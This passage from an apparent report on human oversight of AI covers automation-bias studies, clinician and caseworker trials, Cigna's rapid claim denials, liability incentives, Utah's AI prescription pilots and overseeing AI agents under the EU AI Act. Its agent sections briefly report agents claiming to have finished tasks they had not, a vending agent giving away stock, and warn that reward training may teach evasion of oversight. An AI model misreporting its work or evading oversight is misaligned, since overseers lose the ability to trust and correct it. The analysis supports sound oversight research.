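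This is worrying for oversight, because many organisations adopt AI for tasks it does better than their staff. The result has limits, though, because participants in Cabrera's experiments looked at the same photograph or review as the AI, whereas a caseworker can phone the claimant for information the AI doesn't have.

Later work is somewhat more encouraging. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only ten of the papers included any condition with such feedback, so participants in most of these experiments had no way to learn when the AI was reliable.

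With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), and without it, slightly worse (−0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. A lack of feedback might therefore account for some of the disappointing results with explanations. But the comparison is between different studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could be responsible. Berger and colleagues say the causal claim needs new experiments.

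Feedback is also scarce in many of the jobs where the law requires oversight, and caseworkers who judge disability claims get hardly any.

### Professionals and discriminatory advice

Legislators often want overseers to catch discrimination in particular. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times.

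The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done well or repaid generously. One group decided without AI advice. Another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

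The professionals followed the two systems equally. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

Blind obedience doesn't explain this, because even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice, but they overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. Those preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one, so the AI didn't amplify them. But the professionals didn't filter out the AI's bias either, even though they were free to override its advice.

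The incentives may explain some of the result. The generic models predicted the applicants' performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 91% against 85% in the researchers' own checks), and the professionals' pay depended on performance. This gave them a financial reason to follow accurate but unfair advice. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had the knowledge and power to correct the AI but lacked fitting intentions. An employer that wants its staff to correct discrimination would have to tell them so and change pay incentives that reward ignoring it.

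### Clinicians and language models

Medicine has the most trials of people working with language models. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a model scored 76% and those without access scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

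A better-designed tool helped clinicians more in a trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). The 70 American clinicians used a model that gave its own assessment and compared it with theirs. They scored 82% to 85%, against 75% with conventional resources. But the model alone scored 87%, so there was still no sign that the clinicians' corrections improved on the model's answers. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of this kind and also found that clinicians with a model did not consistently beat the model alone.

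Oversight depends on how clinicians respond when the model is wrong, and high average scores are weak evidence of that. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested this. The 44 physicians each diagnosed up to six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in each group looked at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% in the group given error-free recommendations and 73% in the other group, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

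That average covers all six cases. If the three error-free recommendations had the same effect in both groups, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of this gap reflects the absence of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) can separate helpful changes from harmful ones, because its 46 physicians answered each dermatology question before and after seeing the AI's answer. The AI's help corrected 110 wrong answers and led physicians to abandon 23 right ones, raising accuracy from 71% to 83%. The help was beneficial overall, but physicians might have gained more by deferring to the AI. Alone, it was right on 168 (88%) of the 192 questions for which the researchers reported its accuracy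 in this part of the study.

In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, and the physician kept the correct answer in 31 of them. Physicians also rated whether the sources the AI cited supported its answer. When they thought none did, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who were already doubting their answer may have been more inclined to see support for the AI's. Still, the results qualify the earlier finding that sources make people more sceptical of wrong answers. Sources seem to help when they visibly fail to support the AI's answer, but seem to do harm when they only appear to support it.

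*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of software for diagnosing lung tissue that illustrates the problem of rare errors. The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%, close to the rate in the CT example. Pathologists went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477 readings and confirmed a right one in 4,327. The other 460, or 8.7%, must have ended with a wrong diagnosis. The software made the pathologists more accurate, but their final diagnoses still contained almost four times as many errors as its predictions.

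### Where human correction worked

The most encouraging evidence that people can catch AI errors comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers on a child-welfare hotline there see a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect, and for a time the system showed wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the workers' decisions with the scores the system should have shown. The workers changed their behaviour after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong.

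They had evidence that did not come from the score, because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. A radiologist who reads the scan has a similar advantage over someone who sees only the software's output.

In a later study of the same hotline, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 points. The Joint Research Centre found nearly the opposite. The hotline workers dealt with real families over years and knew some of the tool's weaknesses, whereas the HR and banking professionals made 12 choices between strangers for a small payment. But the smaller gap doesn't prove that the workers'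 decisions were better, since nobody knows what the right gap would have been.

Clinicians don't always copy AI advice in ordinary practice. In a real-world trial described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed patients and prepared a report for the specialist. Researchers tried to tell from the specialists' notes which specialists had received a report, and did little better than chance. The specialists apparently did their own reasoning, though the reports may have mostly contained what they would have written anyway. The test also doesn't show whether they caught the chatbot's mistakes.

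### Judging before seeing the answer

In a study by Everett and colleagues, having clinicians commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's, which might be expected to reduce automation bias, did not improve their scores. Clinicians who judged first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, which is not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first did significantly better, by 9 points.

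That result is weaker evidence against the remedy than it seems. The AI was usually right, so clinicians could score well by agreeing with it, and the trial contained no planted errors that might have rewarded independent judgment. The AI's second opinion may also not have been independent. The researchers saw signs that the clinician's answer influenced it, despite instructions to analyse the case by itself first.

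In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the idea with an AI that was sometimes wrong. People over-relied on the AI less when they had to decide first, wait for its answer or ask for it than when they were just shown an explanation, but they liked these designs less. Deciding first doesn't always prevent over-reliance: all of Chanda and colleagues' physicians did so, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted.

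### Planted errors and feedback

Planting known errors in an overseer's work can measure H and F, and may also improve them. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. They succeeded by occasionally interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. The searchers then kept a more suitable threshold when targets became rare again.

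A welfare office could do the same with invented files, so that no claimant is at risk. This would also supply the feedback that casework lacks. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for such feedback, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and potential biases. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* also proposes stress tests with incentives for overseers, though this remedy is untested.

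If planted errors make people quicker to intervene, they will probably also lead to more false alarms. More false alarms are acceptable if they help people catch bleeds that would otherwise be missed, but not where a wrongful override does more harm than a missed error.

### Showing uncertainty

Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying an AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which a more forceful display did better. Seventy-two trained physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a rating of the advice by three language models from different families. These physicians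 scored 7.6 points higher than the others (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't show which part of the display helped. The traffic light is a second opinion from other AI systems, so it will stay green when all three make the same mistake as the adviser. Physicians who learn to rely on it might look less carefully at the green cases.

Another approach uses uncertainty to decide when a person takes part. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that produce a set of possible answers, guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The system decides when the set has one answer, and a person chooses when it has several. In some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could choose freely. But if the guarantee is 95%, about one set in twenty lacks the right answer. A person who must choose from the set can't correct those errors,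 and never sees the cases where the set contains a single, wrong answer.

### Training

Training alone does not prevent automation bias. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically, but the planted errors still misled many of them. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear whether the course reduced the problem. A general course on language models may also be the wrong kind of training, because overseers most need practice at recognising the particular errors their own system makes.

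### Second readers

Requiring a second person to agree to each override can make overrides reduce total errors instead of increasing them. Suppose every scan on which the first radiologist wants to override the software goes to a second one with the same hit and false-alarm rates, and the hospital overrides only if both agree. If their errors are independent, they jointly catch 49% of the missed bleeds and raise false alarms on 0.25% of the healthy scans. They correct 98 errors and add about 25, so the total falls from 200 to about 127 instead of rising to 550, as it would with the first radiologist alone. The second radiologist reads only 630 scans.

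The result depends on the rule for combining the two radiologists' judgments. If both read everything and either could override alone, they would catch 182 bleeds but produce more than 950 false reports. Letting either one act suits cases where misses do serious harm, but if false alarms are the more serious harm, requiring both to agree is more suitable.

Breast screening offers some evidence about using second readers selectively. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which AI marked suspicious areas and sent only the highest-risk images to two readers. The AI-supported procedure found 244 cancers, compared with 203 under the standard one, with similar rates of false positives and 44% fewer readings. Because the trial tested the AI markings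 and selective second reading together, it doesn't show how often second readers corrected first readers, or how often either corrected the AI.

A second reader helps much less if they copy the first, as with the two people who check a biometric match. The hospital should hide the first reader's verdict from the second, and mix some unflagged scans into the pile so that the second reader can't infer the verdict.

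## Having the power and the time to intervene

An overseer who notices an error needs five things to correct it: formal authority to overrule the system, a working means of doing so, enough time, something safe to fall back on, and an employer who doesn't punish people for using any of these. If each is in place 90% of the time, independently of the others, the overseer can correct only about 59% of the errors they notice. A radiologist who notices 70% of the bleeds a system misses could then correct about 41% of all the bleeds the system misses.

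### From noticing to correcting

A manager can give someone authority in a job description but deny it in practice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes a sensible test from the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems. Placing a person between a system and its decisions does not take the system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. A caseworker who needs two managers' signatures to keep a payment going has little authority if the signatures take a week and the payment stops the next day.

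An intervention also has to work where the decision takes effect. The corrected report did not, because it never reached the emergency department's screens. A welfare office can check this by overriding the decision on an invented claim and seeing what reaches the bank.

Whether stopping a system is safe depends on what happens next. If a benefits office switches off software that recommends ending payments, the payments continue, and a needless stop costs the office some overpaid benefits. If it switches off software that calculates every payment, nobody gets paid. An overseer would be right to hesitate before switching off the second system, even with good reason to think the software was wrong. The decision is much easier if the office can repeat last month's payments while it investigates.

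### Ninety-six seconds a case

Someone who reviews 300 cases in an eight-hour day without breaks has 96 seconds for each. That may be enough to compare two photographs but not to read a disability file.

Some cases also need far more time than the average. If 30 of the 300 take ten minutes each, they use up five hours, leaving 40 seconds for each of the other 270. The overseer also has only those 40 seconds to work out whether a case is one of the 30 that need more time.

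Time spent justifying overrides leaves less of the day for reading cases. If each override requires a ten-minute explanation, twenty overrides take 200 minutes and cut the reading time for every case from 96 seconds to 56. An overseer who has fallen behind by mid-afternoon has a strong reason not to intervene in a doubtful case.

### Mass sign-off at Cigna

In practice, human reviews can be very short. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked whether the diagnosis on a bill was one for which Cigna would pay for the test or treatment. If it wasn't, a Cigna medical director signed the denial, usually in a batch with many others. A former Cigna doctor estimated that a batch of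 50 took ten seconds.

The figures came from internal documents. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time across the whole company. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Working on nothing else for eight hours every weekday, that doctor could have spent about 10 seconds on each claim. At 96 seconds each, they would have taken more than a year and a half of full-time work.

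Cigna published a rebuttal calling the reporting inaccurate. The company says the process, known as PxDx, covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that 94% of the claims it screens are paid automatically. It also says that the review takes place after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care, and that a physician can resubmit a claim with a different diagnosis code. These points are relevant to how much harm the denials did, but they are compatible with ProPublica's count. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims screened, Cigna screened about five million in two months, which is plausible for a company with 18 million members. The rebuttal gives no other figure for the time doctors spent.

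PxDx probably did not involve AI. Cigna describes it as simple sorting technology, without algorithms, AI or machine learning, and Cigna (2025) denied in a court filing that it is an "algorithm". A fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but nothing in the reporting suggests that the software learned from data. The case is therefore evidence about human sign-off rather than about AI. It is still relevant because AI can produce recommendations just as fast, and the doctor's signature would mean no more if a better system had prepared the denial.

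The signature was also the last human step for most patients. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, did appeal after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

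Nobody has yet established whether the process was lawful. Patients sued in California in 2023. The insurance claims of three named plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge let at least some of the others continue with claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition because, as Courthouse News reported, Cigna's terms required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses, and their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed arguing until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action.

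### What employers count

Cigna's medical directors also decided more complicated cases, which nurses had prepared. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) is about Debby Day, who did this work for more than 15 years. The recommendations came from people rather than AI, but she was in much the same position as someone who checks a system's output.

A monthly dashboard that Cigna shared with more than 70 of its doctors gave each type of case a "handle time", which was four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. The journalists multiplied each doctor's cases by their handle times and divided by the hours worked. The results exactly matched the productivity scores of 87% of the doctors. In 2020 Cigna told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk dismissal. A doctor who spent six minutes on every case with a four-minute handle time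 would score only 67%.

Day was slow partly because she was finding errors. One nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of a patient's neck as unnecessary, but the injury was to the hip, and the patient needed the scan. Another had entered a mother's name in place of her newborn's. Correcting these mistakes lowered Day's score because the dashboard measured the number of cases, not the quality of decisions. When she asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, nobody would tell her.

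Cigna disputes this account and called Day a disgruntled former employee. It said that handle times were averages, that it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, and that doctors' pay did not depend on their handle times. But in a 2019 email, Day's manager named transaction volume as a factor in raises and bonuses. The evidence comes from one company's internal documents and a few former employees, so it doesn't show how common such pressure is.

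The two sides also disagreed about which decisions a hurried doctor would make. Cigna argued that approving everything would be quicker, because a denial requires a letter and sometimes a phone call. Day and another former medical director said that denying was quicker, because the nurses had already drafted the wording. People in a hurry probably favour whichever outcome somebody else has prepared. If software drafts a refusal and the overseer has to write an approval from scratch, a productivity target will produce more refusals even if no manager wants them.

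An employer can weaken this incentive by excluding time spent on overrides from the target and by counting the errors that overseers catch. The employer could get that count by planting errors, the same method used to measure attention.

### Blame and personal liability

The overseer's own interests can differ from those of the people affected. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a probability q that the software has wrongly cleared a scan. If a missed bleed is ten times as harmful as a false report, the radiologist should intervene whenever

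10q > 1 − q,

which means whenever q is above about 9%.

Suppose the radiologist wants to avoid blame. If they follow the software and it is wrong, they share the blame with its maker and the hospital, so their share counts as 1. If they override it and are wrong, they bear all the blame, which counts as 3. They will then intervene only if q, the probability that the software is wrong, is greater than 3(1 − q), or above 75%. They would therefore accept many readings that they think are probably wrong. Liability only for missed bleeds would have the opposite effect, since the radiologist could avoid it by reporting every faint shadow.

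Some evidence suggests that people do judge an override more harshly. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in a fictional case in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the physician liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the physician no similar protection. The study used short scenarios rather than real verdicts, but the results suggest that a physician who sees why a particular patient needs unusual treatment takes a legal risk by providing it against the AI's advice.

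Personal liability might also make overseers look more carefully, which would help in a way that a changed threshold does not, but only if they have time to look. For someone with 96 seconds a case, liability would probably mainly change which mistake they prefer to make. An employer can reduce this distortion by promising to defend any override for which the overseer recorded a sensible reason, even if the override turns out to be wrong.

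### Penalties for the provider

Penalties can instead fall on the company that sells the service. Bauer's paper formally models when contractual penalties can make such a company keep people able to take over from its AI. It doesn't model the personal liability of overseers.

In the model, clients can't see whether a provider has capable people in reserve. The provider can make its claim to have them believable by promising to pay if the service fails. But if clients can prove only 60% of failures, the promised payment has to be about 1.7 times the loss to cover it on average. The payment has to be larger still if the AI that checks the work tends to make the same mistakes as the AI that produced it, because fewer failures are detected.

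Courts limit how large a penalty they will enforce. In England, since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, a penalty must not be out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. Bauer assumes courts would enforce a large penalty in full if they recognised keeping capable people in reserve as such an interest, and would otherwise award only the actual loss. Bauer also assumes they would recognise it only when the penalty the market expects them to enforce is large enough to make the promise believable.

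The second assumption makes the law depend on expectations about the law. If m is the multiple of the loss that people expect courts to enforce, the next expected multiple is

m′ = 1 + λF(m),

where F(m) is the share of cases in which a penalty of that size would be believable and λ is the most that courts would add to the actual loss. With Bauer's figures for England, where λ is 3, expectations settle at either 1 or 4, and the tipping point between them is 1.77. At 1, no promise is believable and clients stop paying for human capability. If insurers withdraw cover for long enough, and providers can no longer afford to pay 1.77 times the loss, expectations fall to 1 and stay there even after the insurance returns.

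A computer has checked the core of the mathematics in Lean, so that part of the argument follows from its premises, but the premises are much less certain. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised such an interest, and chose the model's figures from legal sources and earlier work instead of estimating them from data. Bauer also runs a compliance firm. The most useful idea for oversight, which is simpler than the model, is that a penalty can make capable overseers worth paying for only to the extent that someone can prove they were missing.

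### Utah's acne prescriptions

A regulator can also match the physician's role to how much experience people have with a system. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that it had state authorisation for a pilot in Utah (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). The company's AI may issue first prescriptions for topical acne treatments for one year, according to Sunil (2026) in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review.

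For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before the patient gets the medicine. A wrong prescription can still get through if the physician signs without looking or if the patient has left something out. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy, and a physician who reads the same questionnaire as the AI won't know about a pregnancy that the patient didn't mention. A physician who sees only prescriptions also can't notice patients whom the AI wrongly turned away.

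From the 101st patient to the 500th, the physician reviews each decision afterwards, which makes them a delayed form of switch. They can change a patient's treatment or have the system corrected, but the patient may already have used the cream for several days. That delay is tolerable for acne creams, since the usual harm is temporary skin irritation, but it would be a bad arrangement for blood thinners.

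After the 500th patient, the physician checks a weekly sample of prescriptions. They can still protect future patients, after a delay, if they can have the system suspended, but they never see most patients' prescriptions. If the sample is one prescription in ten, then on average nine wrong prescriptions will go unexamined before the physician sees one, regardless of how common the error is. If the AI makes two such errors a week, the physician will first see one after about five weeks, and they still have to recognise it. New errors are most likely to come from a software update, because the earlier, closer reviews covered only the old version.

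Reaching the hundredth patient is a good reason to loosen supervision only if the first hundred cases went well, and even then the evidence is limited. An error that affects one patient in 200 has a 61% chance of not occurring in the first 100 patients and an 8% chance of not occurring in the first 500. If the physician found no errors at all, the true error rate could still be about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500.

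Utah used a similar design in an earlier pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Physicians review the output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, gives a slightly different account, in which a physician reviews the first 250 renewals for each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. Counting by drug class is the better method, because otherwise the first 250 patients could almost all be on common drugs, and the system could then renew a rarely used one with no physician reviewing it in real time.

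### Why AI agents are harder to oversee

A prescription is a single decision that a physician can approve or change. An AI agent plans and carries out many steps toward a goal, and may never present a person with a single decision to approve or change.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) begins with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its office. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to demand, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month it had lost money. A reviewer might have approved any one of those discounts as a way to please a customer. A later version, at the *Wall Street Journal*, gave away a games console, which a reviewer would surely have stopped. Checking individual steps can prevent a loss like the console, but not the accumulated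 loss from the discounts, which appears only when somebody adds up the month's sales.

The same difficulty arises in Baum and colleagues' example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. The agent handles dozens of messages an hour. At 40 an hour, spending 90 seconds checking each one would take the leader's whole working day, and the leader would do better to answer the messages personally. Reading a monthly summary takes much less time, but by then a student may have gone weeks without supervision.

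### Approving and interrupting

Many agents ask permission before they take certain steps, such as running a command or deleting a file. Each request lets the user block the step, but there can be a great many requests. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent approve 93% of them. Careful users could also approve most requests, because a good agent mostly asks to do sensible things. But people tend to miss rare targets, such as one dangerous request among hundreds of harmless ones.

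Users also change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the same agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving actions beforehand to intervening when needed.

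This may be an improvement, since someone who steps in when the work goes wrong could be paying more attention than someone who approves every request. But experienced users may simply give the agent harder tasks, and the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments. Programmers can also usually undo an agent's mistakes by restoring an earlier version of their work, which isn't possible when an agent has sent a confidential email.

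### Setting limits in advance

Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of an automated process into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Continuous monitoring defeats the purpose of having an agent, so the overseer has to rely more on planning, teaching and learning. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight and think it should supplement direct intervention rather than replace it.

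In the secretary example, the research leader first specifies what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter in unclear cases, and when it must ask. For instance, the agent may decline routine requests from journalists but must ask the leader first when the journalist is also a long-standing collaborator. The leader can test these instructions on simulated messages before the agent answers real ones.

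The agent then works without approval for each step and messages the leader when one of the agreed conditions arises. Some limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation. For example, if the leader doesn't want it to open the personnel files, the surest way to prevent this is to give it no access to them.

Next, the leader inspects what the agent did, looking for patterns across many messages. Suppose that in one week it sent an unpublished manuscript to six people. Each had asked for it and had a good reason to read it, but together the six emails circulated confidential work more widely than the leader would have allowed. The leader had not thought to mention a limit on sharing, because a human secretary would have picked up the group's habits or asked about them.

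Finally, the leader revises the instructions so that the agent must ask before sending any unpublished work, and the cycle starts again. The instructions will never be complete. Baum and colleagues regard them as reasons that usually hold but can have exceptions, and expect each round of inspection to uncover some that nobody had foreseen.

The weakness of anticipatory oversight is that people learn from harm after it has happened. The six recipients, for example, still have the manuscript. The approach therefore suits work in which early mistakes are small or reversible. A leader who uses it elsewhere should start with tight limits and loosen them slowly, as Utah does.

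### Four ways it can fail

Baum and colleagues identify four kinds of failure, and say who should answer for each.

- **Specification:** the leader's instructions leave out something that their role required, such as the duty to supervise students. The leader answers.
- **Translation:** the system can't turn adequate instructions into a form the agent can use. For example, it might reduce "give students priority" to a rule about university email addresses, which misses students who write from private accounts. The provider answers.
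- **Compliance:** the agent has usable instructions and doesn't follow them. The provider answers.
- **Inspection:** nobody properly examines what the agent did. The leader answers if they skipped the inspection, and the provider if the system's records were unusable.

The list helps because the same harm can have any of these causes. A student whose request for a meeting got no reply can't tell whether the leader forgot to mention students or the agent ignored the instruction. Finding out requires a record of the instructions and of what the agent did. The agent's report isn't enough, since Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and others in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

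### Answering without being at fault

Sometimes an agent will cause harm that nobody foresaw, even though the leader wrote sensible instructions and inspected the results carefully. Baum and colleagues hold that the leader must still answer for it. They call this strict moral answerability, by analogy with strict liability in law, which doesn't depend on intention or negligence.

Being answerable, in their sense, means owing an explanation to the people affected. The leader might justify what happened, for example by showing that the meetings the agent declined really were less urgent, or might offer an excuse, admitting that the instructions were inadequate but explaining why the leader could not reasonably have known that. The leader is open to blame only if they can do neither. The student is entitled to an answer even if the leader can't reconstruct why the agent acted as it did.

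The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable for what they did only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. This suggests an objection, because nobody can respond to a harm they could not foresee. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that the person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type. The leader could not foresee the particular email that exposed a confidential draft, but knew that emails can do this and could set limits accordingly.

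This reply is persuasive for familiar types of harm but weaker for wholly new ones, which nobody would have thought to take precautions against. Baum and colleagues partly avoid the problem by limiting answerability to harms that the leader's role required them to guard against. Somebody then has to decide how broadly to describe those harms, since "leaks of confidential work" covers far more than "emails to the wrong person".

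Answerability without fault is useful because the student knows whom to ask for an explanation before anyone has established what went wrong. The leader and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm, so neither can avoid answering by blaming the other. But an explanation doesn't compensate the student, and Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay. They also confine the theory to one person in charge of one or more agents, so it doesn't yet cover an agent whose principal is an institution, such as a welfare office or a hospital. Institutions make most of the high-stakes decisions for which such a theory would be useful.

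### An illusion of control

Written instructions and inspection records could make an agent look well controlled when nobody is controlling it. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this objection and warn that an organisation could carry out the whole cycle to satisfy an auditor without changing anything.

They reply that three features of the method make such theatre easier to recognise, though they concede that none of them prevents it. Proper instructions contain reasons and exceptions, which a box-ticking document lacks. Proper inspection examines patterns across many actions instead of just recording that an inspection took place. The person in charge must also answer for harm, whether or not the paperwork is in order.

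The reply is fair but incomplete, because someone has to look to notice that oversight is only for show. An outsider could test for this by changing one instruction and checking whether the agent behaves differently. They could also insert a forbidden pattern, such as a series of refusals to students, into a copy of the agent's records and see whether the person in charge finds it. If the agent's behaviour stays the same and the person misses the pattern, the documents are not controlling anything.

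Baum and colleagues add that the leader must be able to express the instructions as reasons, interpret the agent's actions in light of them, and revise them quickly enough to affect what the agent does next. They think current agents meet these requirements only in a trivial sense. If high-risk agents can't be overseen effectively unless these requirements are met, the right response is to postpone using those agents.

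### Can Article 14 fit AI agents?

The EU's AI Act doesn't contain the term "agent". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) think legislators left it out deliberately because they wanted to regulate what systems do rather than how developers build them. Agents clearly meet the Act's definition of an AI system. The dispute is whether Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, makes sense for software that companies buy to work unsupervised.

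Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight looks ill-suited to agents. In their view, it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the supply chain has a distinct role. An agent that starts using new tools and adapts to what it finds can violate all three assumptions. They conclude that policymakers will have to change their approach soon.

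Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14. Records that an overseer can compare with the instructions help them understand and monitor the agent. Instructions that include reasons help the overseer interpret the agent's output. Being able to revise those instructions, together with built-in limits and handovers, lets the overseer override or stop the agent. The provider would have to build these features, and the deployer would have to use them.

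This division of labour creates a legal risk for careful deployers. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's heavier duties. Baum and colleagues say it is an open question whether writing detailed instructions for an agent could count as such a modification. If it did, the law would discourage organisations from giving agents the instructions that make oversight possible. The Commission could remove this risk with brief guidance. According to Nannini and colleagues, however, its AI Office had published nothing specifically about agents as of early 2026.

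Nannini and colleagues take a position between the other two. They think the Act can apply to agents, and set out twelve steps providers could take to comply. But they conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They also warn that training by reward may teach an agent to evade oversight. Their conclusion about high-risk agents is close to what Baum and colleagues say about postponing deployment, so the two papers disagree less about today's agents than their general conclusions suggest.

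The answer also matters for fewer agents than one might expect, because Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. The research leader's AI secretary is probably not high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, so from December 2027 its provider will have to show that somebody can oversee it effectively, even if it sends rejections one at a time and each looks reasonable.

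## Oversight by institutions, the public and the people affected

An overseer who reviews an AI agent's rejections one at a time can't decide whether the agent should be screening job applicants at all. Someone with more authority has to decide that, and can also demand proof that the human checks work, audit the results and withdraw a system that does harm. Gaube and colleagues treat human oversight as one layer of this larger structure. They borrow the idea from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whose model runs from staff and managers up to regulators and governments.

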